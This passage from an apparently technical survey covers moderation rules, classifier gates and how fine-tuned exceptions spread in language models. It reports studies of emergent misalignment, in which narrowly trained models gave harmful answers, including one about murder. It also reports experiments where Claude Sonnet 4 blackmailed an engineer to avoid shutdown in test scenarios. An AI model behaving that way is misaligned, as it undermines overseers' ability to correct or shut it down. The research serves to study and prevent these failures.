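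On both datasets, the delegation rules had higher precision than the classifier alone. They also beat the ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia comments but not on Reddit comments, probably because the classifier was weak on Reddit. Its precision there was 58% even when it flagged only comments it scored above 0.93. For two slurs, reporting every comment that contained the word worked better than consulting the classifier.

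Some participants received a list of the words that the classifier relied on most often. The list was meant to help, but on Reddit these participants' combined rules had lower precision than the ordinary keyword rules. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common words with low precision, such as a swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility.

For a fixed set of keywords, conditional delegation is the same as letting a classifier restore what a word filter removes. This can raise precision considerably if the filter and the classifier make different mistakes. But a toxic comment without any of the keywords stays up whatever the classifier predicts, and the experiment did not count such comments. Lai and colleagues argue that volunteers with little time care more about precision than about finding every violation. Moderators of one Reddit community had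 asked them to shut down an earlier version of the classifier because of its false alarms.

The gate here depends on the comment's content, so a moderator can predict when it will open. Other systems base the gate on the model's predicted probability, or use learning to defer, which trains the gate to select which cases to pass to a person.

### Written policies, examples and changing rules

A language model can apply a policy supplied as text, so in principle the policy's owner can change it without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

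Majumdar and colleagues tested how well this works on 4,000 Bluesky posts they had labeled by hand. One version of the instructions contained the whole policy, about 3,000 words of label definitions, the reasons behind them and detailed rules. Another replaced the reasons and detailed rules with examples, ten posts for each label and ten harmless ones. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,000 posts chosen at random.

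| System | Written policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own labels, for comparison | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts violated the policy, so small differences mean little. Bluesky's own labels were always right on these posts but covered only 12% of the violations. Using examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the written policy with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, compared with label definitions alone.

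The choice of examples also mattered, and typical violations worked best. When Majumdar and colleagues instead selected the past violations most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This was probably because the similar examples were all violations, while the harmless examples came from the accounts of news organisations, universities and other institutions. The instructions therefore contained no harmless post that resembled the one under review, and a log of failures lacks such examples too.

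Training a model on one set of rules can make it harder to use with another. Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. The general model from which its developers had built it scored 0.44 with the same policy. (Some classifiers also flag categories beyond those in their instructions.)

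Even general models may use only part of a policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to quote the rules that supported their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labeled. Forty percent of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a quoted rule isn't necessarily the cause of a decision. Still, editing a rule that a model never uses wouldn't change its decisions, and the study doesn't establish how models respond when a policy changes.

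In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle changes in rules. They gave more than 20 models the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for comments on a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Each set allowed everything it did not forbid. The shopping rules forbid all insults, for example, while the esports rules forbid only insults about gender. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models fall back on their safety training when the rules permit offensive language.

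That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The esports rules permit general insults, the most common type of offence in the test set, so many fewer texts violate those rules. As the example of 1,000,000 posts shows, precision falls when violations become rarer, even if error rates stay the same. A better test would compare the share of permissible texts that the model flagged under each set of rules. The labels may also contain the same errors as the models, because a committee of three language models assigned most of them and people settled only the cases where all three disagreed. Adding two examples to the instructions raised the average F1 score of six models by 0.03, and by 0.07 under the programming forum's rules. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may follow unusual rules better.

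Son and colleagues prepare for policy changes by putting the rules after the models. Separate classifiers detect specific things, such as weapons, violence or the presence of children, and a hand-written formula combines their answers. A platform for children might remove a picture if it contains

children AND (weapons OR violence).

When the policy changes, the platform edits the formula and keeps the classifiers. Their training labels remain valid because whether a post shows a weapon, for example, doesn't depend on the policy. The platform still needs some posts labeled under the new policy to set each classifier's threshold, but the method then finds the thresholds within seconds.

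### Changing a rule beneath a trained model

A model that corrects fixed rules depends on them, so even improving the rules can cause problems. Sculley and colleagues call the general problem a *correction cascade*. A team that has a model for one task but needs to solve a slightly different one trains a second model, which takes the first model's output and learns a small correction. Improving either model can then make the whole system worse, which they call an *improvement deadlock*.

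Suppose AutoModerator's "tren" rule removes 100 comments a month, 90 of them because they contain harmless words such as "entrenched". The owner trains a model to restore wrongly removed comments and gives it the name of the rule as an input. The model learns to restore everything this rule removes, which is right 90 times out of 100. A moderator then changes the rule to match only the whole word. The rule now removes 10 comments a month, all correctly, but the model restores all 10, so readers still see the same 100 comments as before.

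When the learned part is a numerical correction, repairing the fixed formula can make the results worse. In the earlier example of delivery times, the formula was 12 minutes too short for 8 out of 10 uphill addresses, so boosting added 9.6 minutes to the estimate for every uphill address, leaving an average error of 3.8 minutes. If someone repairs the formula so that it is exact for all 10, the learned correction still adds 9.6 minutes to each estimate, and the average error rises to 9.6 minutes. Sculley and colleagues warn of the same problem when another team quietly corrects a badly calibrated input, since the model has probably adapted to the old errors.

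Retiring a rule exposes the model to kinds of posts it has never handled. Suppose the platform with 1,000,000 posts trained its classifier only on what the rules left up, and then retires all the rules. The classifier now receives the 18,000 violating posts that the rules used to remove. If it recognises only 30% of them, the number of violations that stay up rises from 2,400 to 15,000, half of all violations. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, still improves from 50% to 61% because more of the posts it receives are violations, so a team that checked only precision would think the change had gone well.

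Sculley and colleagues suggest two ways out of a correction cascade. The team can build the correction into the first model by adding inputs that distinguish the cases, or it can build a separate model for the new task. The whole-word match is an example of the first, provided the owner also withdraws or retrains the restoring model. When an input changes, they recommend keeping a frozen copy of the old version until the team has thoroughly tested the new one. In moderation, this would mean using the old rules and the model trained around them together until a model for the new rules is ready. The frozen copy can become outdated in the meantime, and maintaining two versions takes work.

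Rules Hub and two other new Reddit tools will eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator, which will keep its other functions, according to The Next Web (2026). One moderator, quoted by the design company ZURB, called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of the community's 8 rules. A Reddit vice president conceded that the new tool was "not even close" to replacing the old one, and Android Authority reports that Reddit does not consider it ready for larger or more complicated communities. Testing a rule on older posts should help moderators decide when to switch, but only if those posts include the ones that AutoModerator removed, since those are the cases that the language model will take over.

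## Do exceptions taught to a language model spread to other cases?

Exceptions taught to a language model often spread, but how far depends on the examples, the model and the length of training. An owner usually teaches an exception by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The old behaviour and the exception then depend on the same adjustable numbers, unlike the keyword rules and the classifier in a moderation system, which are separate. No separate component decides when the exception applies, so the model has to learn that as well as what to do.

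### Overflow and sticking

The closest evidence comes from language models used as classifiers. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Each model read a question and a conversation, then answered "1" or "0". One training set had about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labeled by whether the user wanted help with cyber harm such as hacking or fraud. Because the question is part of the input, an owner should be able to give the classifier a new task just by changing the question.

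Martin and Roger found that this failed in two ways. In *overflow*, the classifier applied a broader category than the question specified. After training on cyber harm, it also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation when asked only about cyber attacks. In *sticking*, it kept giving its old answers after the question changed. When asked whether the user was French, it still tended to answer yes for the kinds of harm it had seen in training, though it had answered this question correctly before training.

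The training data help explain both faults. The harmless conversations in the cyber set were about topics like defending a network or testing it with permission. No chemical weapons request was labeled "0", so the rules "flag cyber harm" and "flag any harm" fit the examples equally well. The question was also always the same, so the model could ignore it without making any training errors. A log that contains only a filter's mistakes has the same weakness.

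Further training on general instructions largely corrected both faults and made the classifier only slightly worse at its original task. A related test with 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples showed that the order of training mattered. Each classification example contributed one token (a word or part of a word) to the loss, while the average answer to an instruction contributed about 4,000. When Martin and Roger shuffled the two kinds together, the instructions outweighed the classification examples. When they trained on classification first and instructions afterwards, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on classification alone.

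The same kind of training also helped with cases it did not cover. A classifier trained only on cyber harm became better at spotting AI agents that secretly did things nobody had asked for, achieving 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on such agents. This would suit an owner who wants a general alarm, but someone who wants to send only cyber attacks to a specialist team would have to handle the other cases the classifier flags.

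### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects much further from the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about killing people and taking over the world, while a copy trained on secure code did not. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the values developers tried to instil. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the often-cited 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions selected for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

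More owners might want a model to stop refusing requests on one subject than to write insecure code. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested this change for cybersecurity and for safety in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including bias, privacy, and medical and legal questions. The models complied more on the chosen subject but also refused less in unrelated areas. Removing refusals about safety had the wider effect.

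Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored refusals there, while the model still refused less on the chosen subject. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that the exception was more likely to spread between subjects that the model represented similarly in its early layers.

### How common are the broad effects?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in other models. They fine-tuned copies of 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separate copies on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. Given an opening about what the speaker would do after being betrayed, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure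 code described a murder.

They counted a model as affected if its insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy. The comparison matters because fine-tuning on harmless material can also make a model less aligned. The table shows the difference in two training runs, and how much of the coding task the model had learned at the last checkpoint before a significant difference appeared. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.)

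| Model | Parameters | Difference, run 1 | Difference, run 2 | Task learned at last safe checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% |

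Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs. Three showed it in one run, and the other seven showed no consistent sign of it. This is good evidence that narrow training doesn't always have broad effects. The results are less reassuring for large models, because all three open models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect at least once, compared with two of the nine smaller ones.

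Early stopping often avoided the problem. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the difference became significant. GPT-4o's developer doesn't give customers access to checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained it with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 3% of the default. The difference fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Both methods take little extra compute, but a result counted as safe whenever the test found no significant difference. By that standard, a difference of 1.34 points in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counted as no effect.

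The effects of training on reckless medical advice were harder to contain. All 12 models gave significantly worse answers to the same sentence openings, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since many of the openings concerned safety and harm, which reckless medical advice also involves. Some of the change was therefore close to what the training had taught. On a separate test of truthfulness, which was further from the training material, 7 of the 12 models got worse. Early stopping avoided this in 4 of the 6 cases analysed while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

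Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the misalignment but cast doubt on how easily more training can reverse it. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky and a sound answer. The first round made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

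The sound answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Length therefore explains much of why the cure seemed quick and lasting, but it doesn't explain the original misalignment. When an owner teaches a model an exception by example, and those examples differ from the others in length or style, the model may learn to respond to that difference instead of the condition the owner had in mind.

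Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides another control. The researchers fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Some of the misalignment apparently came from fine-tuning itself rather than bad content, so a test without a harmless comparison set would overestimate the exception's effect.

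### Is an unconditional change easier to learn?

One explanation for spread is that an unconditional change is easier to learn than a conditional one, which also requires the model to recognise the cases where it applies. If all the training examples come from inside the exception, both changes fit them perfectly. For example, if a model is trained to restore posts using only posts that a filter removed by mistake, restoring every removed post fits the examples as well as restoring only the mistaken removals.

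A small calculation makes the argument more exact. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's score for complying with a request by

b + w·z,

where z is 1 for requests inside the exception and 0 for all others. The number b is the unconditional part of the change and w the conditional part. Both start at zero, and the examples require a total change of 4. If every example comes from inside the exception, z is always 1, so each training step changes b and w by the same amount. Both end at 2, and requests outside the exception shift by 2, half the intended change.

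Real requests have many features in common. If nine features occur in every request and only one marks the exception, then by the same calculation, requests outside the exception receive nine tenths of the change. Adding training examples from outside the exception, with their old answers, removes the problem, because the only way to fit both kinds of example is to put the whole change on the feature that marks the exception.

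Several results fit this sum, though a language model is far more complicated. Overflow appeared when the data had no other kinds of harm labeled "0". When Mushtaq and colleagues added examples from the affected areas, the refusals they had accidentally weakened mostly returned. Their finding about similar subjects also fits, because similar representations share more features. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal representations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions.

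Soligo and colleagues (2026) found general misalignment easier to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this work, also looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They found no meaningful case where a model fitted the advice as well as the others but gave better answers elsewhere. This suggests that a narrow solution is hard to find by changing the schedule, which affects only how training moves through the possible solutions. Every run used the same one-sided examples, so the experiment did not test whether better examples would help.

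The timing of the effect is a problem for the simple argument. In the calculation, the unconditional change grows together with the intended one from the first step. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, most affected models learned nearly all of the task before they became broadly misaligned, and progress on the task barely correlated with the alignment score. Truthfulness was more closely related to progress on the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it was already declining when the model had learned about 6% of the task.

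Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviour closer to the training task changes earlier. That could explain both patterns, but it means "unconditional" is too simple a description. Training on insecure code seems to affect some nearby behaviour at once and more distant behaviour only if training continues. An unconditional change is easier when the examples don't penalise it and the model handles the two kinds of case in the same way. Whether the model handles them in the same way depends on what it learned before fine-tuning.

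### Earlier training that makes fine-tuning more selective

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) varied what a model had learned beforehand. They used tiny two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. In each sequence, the model saw four strings of five symbols, each followed by an answer, and then had to answer for a fifth string. The answer was always the string's first symbol in some sequences and the last in others, and the model had to infer the task from the four examples.

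One group of models followed a *balanced* curriculum, practising both tasks equally often throughout. The other followed an *imbalanced* curriculum, which began with 90% of one task and 10% of the other and moved gradually to an equal mix. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task by outputting a special refusal symbol. To preserve the other task, they included it with its ordinary answers in 10% of the fine-tuning sequences.

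Models from both groups learned the refusal, but the balanced models also refused many sequences from the task they should have kept performing, especially early in fine-tuning, which the imbalanced models rarely did. Since both groups had the same fine-tuning examples, the difference must have come from the earlier training.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled parts of the models before fine-tuning. They replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average value. This block combines information from different positions in the sequence.

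| Accuracy without the second attention block | First-symbol task | Last-symbol task |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced curriculum | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced curriculum | 2.06% | 99.1% |

Both tasks depended on this block in the balanced models, but in the imbalanced models only the first-symbol task did, and the last-symbol task relied mainly on another part of the layer. Further tests showed that refusals used whichever parts had performed the original task, so changing the shared block for one task in a balanced model also affected the other. The early wave of wrong refusals in the balanced models also fits the argument about unconditional change. These models apparently learned to refuse more generally first and only later limited refusals to the right task.

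A second experiment used made-up sentences about people and a set of rules, such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder". The share of training sentences that broke the rules stayed at 40% in one curriculum and rose from 5% to 80% in the other. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, models from both curricula almost never broke a rule when generating text freely. But with prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, models from the constant curriculum were more likely to break it. A test that only samples ordinary output could therefore miss old behaviour that remains after fine-tuning.

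It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, which learn thousands of overlapping skills from data that doesn't divide easily into two tasks. The refusal comparison also used only models that had mastered both tasks, all 100 of the imbalanced models but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones. And an owner who fine-tunes a finished model can't change the order of its earlier training. The experiment still shows that two models with the same ordinary performance can differ greatly in how far the same exception spreads.

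### Exceptions missed and exceptions misused

A model can also fail to apply an exception where it should. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) measured both faults in 12 existing language models without any fine-tuning. Its 107 scenarios, based on professional codes, cover honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, a doctor should normally tell patients the truth, but guidance permits withholding information that would itself cause the patient serious harm. Twenty-four scenarios tested such exceptions, including cases where the conditions for the exception were met, cases where they weren't, and cases close to the boundary.

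In the relevant responses, models missed an applicable exception 3.5% of the time and wrongly invoked one 1.3% of the time. On average, they scored 2.5 percentage points lower on exceptions than on ordinary rules, but leaving out just one of the ten scenario templates could change this to anything from 5.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Three language models judged the answers, and no professionals checked the scenarios.

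A separate experiment shows how a low average can hide over-use. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote medical scenarios in which a doctor had to keep a patient's information confidential. Each had a low-stakes version and a version in which the possible harm was greater, but still below the level at which the professional rules permit disclosure. Ten of the 12 models did worse in the high-stakes version, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. The models seemed to disclose more readily as the harm became more serious, even though the exception still didn't apply.

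Fine-tuning can produce both faults in the same model. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to review actions that an agent had prepared, such as purchase orders. The agent should withdraw an order if the evidence for it proves invalid, unless other evidence is enough to support it. It should also withdraw actions that depend on a revoked permission but keep those with independent permission. In every test, the instructions stated the full policy and included worked examples.

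Abouzahra compared two sets of 3,000 training scenarios. The original set contained no actions with alternative evidence. The enriched set added such actions, along with examples of both kinds of permission. He trained one model on the original set and three on the enriched set, each with slightly different instructions. He then tested the models on types of scenario found in neither set.

| Decisions in new types of scenario | No special training | Original set | Enriched set, three models |
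|---|---|---|---|
| Required withdrawals made | 6 of 188 | 88 of 188 | 125 to 161 of 188 |
| Still-supported actions wrongly withdrawn | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0 or 1 of 34 |
| Actions withdrawn after their permission was revoked | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26 to 41 of 55 |
| Actions with independent permission kept | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6 to 9 of 18 |

The model trained on the original set learned to withdraw actions when some of their evidence failed, but it usually overlooked the exception for other evidence. This is close to overflow, because the model applied the new behaviour beyond its stated limits. The fault did not show in the average score, as overall agreement with the correct policy rose from 54% to 79%. The untrained model made no such mistakes, but only because it hardly ever withdrew anything.

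The enriched set almost eliminated the wrong withdrawals in cases with other evidence. In the permission cases, the models withdrew more of the actions that had lost their permission, but also more of those with independent permission. Examples of both kinds were evidently not enough for the models to tell them apart reliably.

Training also made the models worse at following a rule that neither training set covered. The policy prohibits certain combinations of actions and requires the agent to scale back the last action. The untrained model did this correctly in 5 of 19 cases, and a larger untrained model did so in 14. The model trained on the original set never did it, and the three trained on the enriched set did it in at most 3 cases. As with sticking, the models had largely stopped following an instruction that was still present.

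These results suggest that training data need matched cases on both sides of an exception, but they don't prove it, because each model was trained only once and the enriched set differed from the original in several ways. Gaps in coverage also can't explain every failure. None of the four trained models reported any of the illegitimate messages they received in the main tests, although about 24% of the training steps included such a report. Abouzahra lists possible causes but did not identify which one was responsible.

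### Giving reasons as well as rules

Matched examples become impractical when an owner can't foresee all the cases. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic argues for teaching a model the reasons behind its rules. The document describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training.

The document acknowledges that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgment, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and considers firm rules most appropriate where mistakes would be severe, judgment may not be reliable enough, or flexibility would encourage manipulation.

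Askell and colleagues write that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this wouldn't benefit the person. They worry that Claude could generalise from this to "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs. This is the view of Claude's developer, and the example is hypothetical. The experiments on insecure code and medical advice make such an effect plausible, but they trained models on harmful answers. A well-meant rule that is sometimes unhelpful might have a much weaker effect, or none.

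*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on a related question. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions to reach its goals in invented scenarios. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Across three kinds of scenario, it took the harmful action 22% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to respect rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The model took the same kinds of action in both sets, but the new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation.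 Training on the best version of the new set lowered the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient training data was conversations in which the model advised a user who had an ethical dilemma, which looked quite different from the tests. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with added reasoning, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the answers, as the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

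| Training data | Harmful actions in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss the ethics | About 3% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The rates in the table are experimental findings, but Kutasov and colleagues are interpreting them when they say the reasons themselves made the difference. Their interpretation is reasonable. However, responses written with an extra instruction may also have been better in other ways, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The experiments also used only one company's models and tests. To support their interpretation, the researchers note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations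 far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about any one method.

The researchers in these experiments wanted good behaviour to spread from the training examples to as many other situations as possible. The three kinds of test scenario also contained no exceptions. The harmful action was always wrong, so a model that never took any drastic action would have scored perfectly. Teaching the reason for an exception might help a model recognise where the exception ends, since someone who knows why doctors may sometimes withhold information can see when that justification doesn't apply. But it might equally encourage the model to extend the exception to every case where the reason seems relevant, including cases the owner meant to exclude. To find out, researchers would have to teach the same exception with and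 without its reason, then compare the model's behaviour in cases the exception covers and cases it doesn't.

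## How can a learned override be kept inside its gap, and how is spread measured?

The most dependable way to confine an override is to leave the rules unchanged and add a separate gate, setting its threshold by counting the cases that the rules get right and the combined system gets wrong. Changing the training data or the loss can also reduce spread, but doesn't guarantee the result in any particular case. No gate is perfect, so an owner first needs to know what rate of mistaken openings would make the override do more harm than good.

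### How many misfires cancel the benefit?

Suppose a set of rules decides 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 wrong. The gate opens on 60% of these mistakes, and the learned component answers 80% of those correctly, so it fixes 5,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2,400 cases. The gate also opens on 2% of the 95,000 cases that the rules got right. If the component gets half of those wrong, it breaks 95,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 950 cases. Total errors fall from 5,000 to 3,550.

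Fixes and breakages cancel out when the misfire rate is

m = (e × g × a) / ((1 − e) × b),

where e is the rules' error rate, g is the share of their mistakes on which the gate opens, a is the component's accuracy on those mistakes, and b is the share of misfires that end in a wrong answer. In this example, m is 0.024 / 0.475, or about 5%. Above that rate, the override does net harm.

Better rules leave less room for misfires. If the rules are wrong on only 1% of cases and the other figures stay the same, the break-even rate drops to just under 1%. In the original example, it also drops to about 1% if breaking a case does five times as much harm as fixing one does good.

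### Mixing in cases the rules get right

Training on the rules' correct decisions as well as their failures stops the component from succeeding by always reversing them, but the proportions matter. Schapire's filter supplies equal numbers of each, so if the rules are wrong on 5% of cases, every failure counts 19 times as much as a correct decision. If the rules get a certain kind of post wrong 10% of the time, then in 100 such posts the 10 failures have a total weight of 190 and the 90 correct decisions a weight of 90. A component that can't tell these posts apart would override the rules on all of them, correcting 10 decisions and making 90 wrong. An owner can still train on a balanced mixture, but should convert the component's probabilities back to the real proportions before setting a threshold.

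For language models, the mixed-in cases are examples of behaviour that should stay the same. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields to test whether a model could learn the narrow behaviour without becoming harmful elsewhere. One safeguard added ordinary instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the training data. Another selected these examples by favouring answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. It left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent.

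The table first gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which measures spread, and then the percentage for questions in the field of training. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned.

| General questions / field of training (%) | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| Random examples added | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
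| Selected examples added | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |

The selected examples reduced spread by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. This is a strong result for so little extra data, but each figure comes from a single training run. The general test also had only eight questions, each in three formats, so it would not detect spread to subjects those questions don't cover.

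### Penalizing departures from the old output

The penalty in the last row of the table changes the loss to

task loss + λ × (divergence between the new and original models' outputs).

The divergence is relative entropy, which was also used to keep a boosted model close to hand-written rules. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning examples, so it also penalised the change the training was meant to produce. The narrow behaviour fell by 31% to 62%.

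Penalizing every correction also shrinks the ones that are needed. For example, the delivery-time formula is 12 minutes too short for late deliveries. If the loss is the squared error plus λ times the squared correction, the best correction for those deliveries is 12 / (1 + λ) minutes. With λ = 0.5, this is 8 minutes, which leaves the estimate 4 minutes short. A larger λ reduces unwanted changes to the estimates for punctual deliveries but repairs less of the gap. Applying the penalty only to cases the rules get right avoids this conflict, but the owner then needs a sample of those cases, as with mixed data. A hard bound on a residual has a similar weakness because it limits the size of corrections everywhere, including inside the gap.

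How much the penalty hinders learning depends on how far the desired behaviour is from the old one. Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators, while the penalised model scored 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, however, the penalised model scored 44.6%, slightly above the ordinary model's 41.6%.

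### A gate trained on the errors of both parts

Mixed data and penalties both leave a single model to learn what to change and where. A separate gate takes over the second task. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call one way of training it *learning to defer*. Their model either answers a case or passes it to a decision-maker that training can't change, such as a doctor. A fixed set of rules can take the doctor's place. The loss on each case is

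(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the decision-maker's loss,

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. Training therefore teaches the gate to predict which of the two will do better.

An older method, rejection learning, penalizes the model by a fixed amount for every case it declines to answer. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true of people or rules. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. It would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, a forum's model may be unsure about sarcastic posts but still judge them better than a word list does.

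Training such a gate requires the right answers and the rules' outputs for a representative set of cases. If the gate and the model are trained together, the training loss counts the model's answers only on the cases the gate assigns to it, so its answers to other cases can be arbitrary. These arbitrary answers can cause harm if the gate mistakenly assigns the model a case that the rules should handle.

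### When confidence is a poor gate

Many systems use a simpler gate that opens whenever the first classifier's confidence is low. This is common in *cascades*, where a classifier that uses little compute handles the easy cases and one that uses more takes the rest. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this gate works as well as the best possible one if cases rank in the same order by the first classifier's chance of being right as by its advantage over the second.

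A confidence gate can easily apply a component trained for one gap to cases the rules handle better. Suppose the rules are right about 60% of sarcastic posts and 70% of posts that quote abuse, while the component is right about 30% and 95%, respectively. The gate opens first for sarcasm, where the rules are less accurate, and accuracy there drops by 30 points. It should open for quotations instead, where accuracy would rise by 25 points.

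Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence does badly:

- **Specialists.** The second classifier had trained on every available dog picture but as few as 2% of the other pictures. The confidence gate took no account of this, so it could send the specialist pictures of other things.
- **Label noise.** Both classifiers had trained on data with random labels for some classes. The first had low confidence on those classes, but the second was no better, so sending it the cases achieved nothing.
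- **Shifted data.** Some classes had 500 training images and others 50, while all were equally common in the test. The second classifier coped better with the rare classes, but the first classifier's confidence didn't reflect this advantage.

In all three, a small network trained to predict the difference between the classifiers made a better gate. In one version, the target was +1 where only the second classifier was right, −1 where only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. If the first classifier is a set of rules, +1 marks a possible fix and −1 a possible negative flip. A log of the rules' failures never contains the −1 cases. But when the dog specialist had also seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and the learned gate fitted its training data much better than new images.

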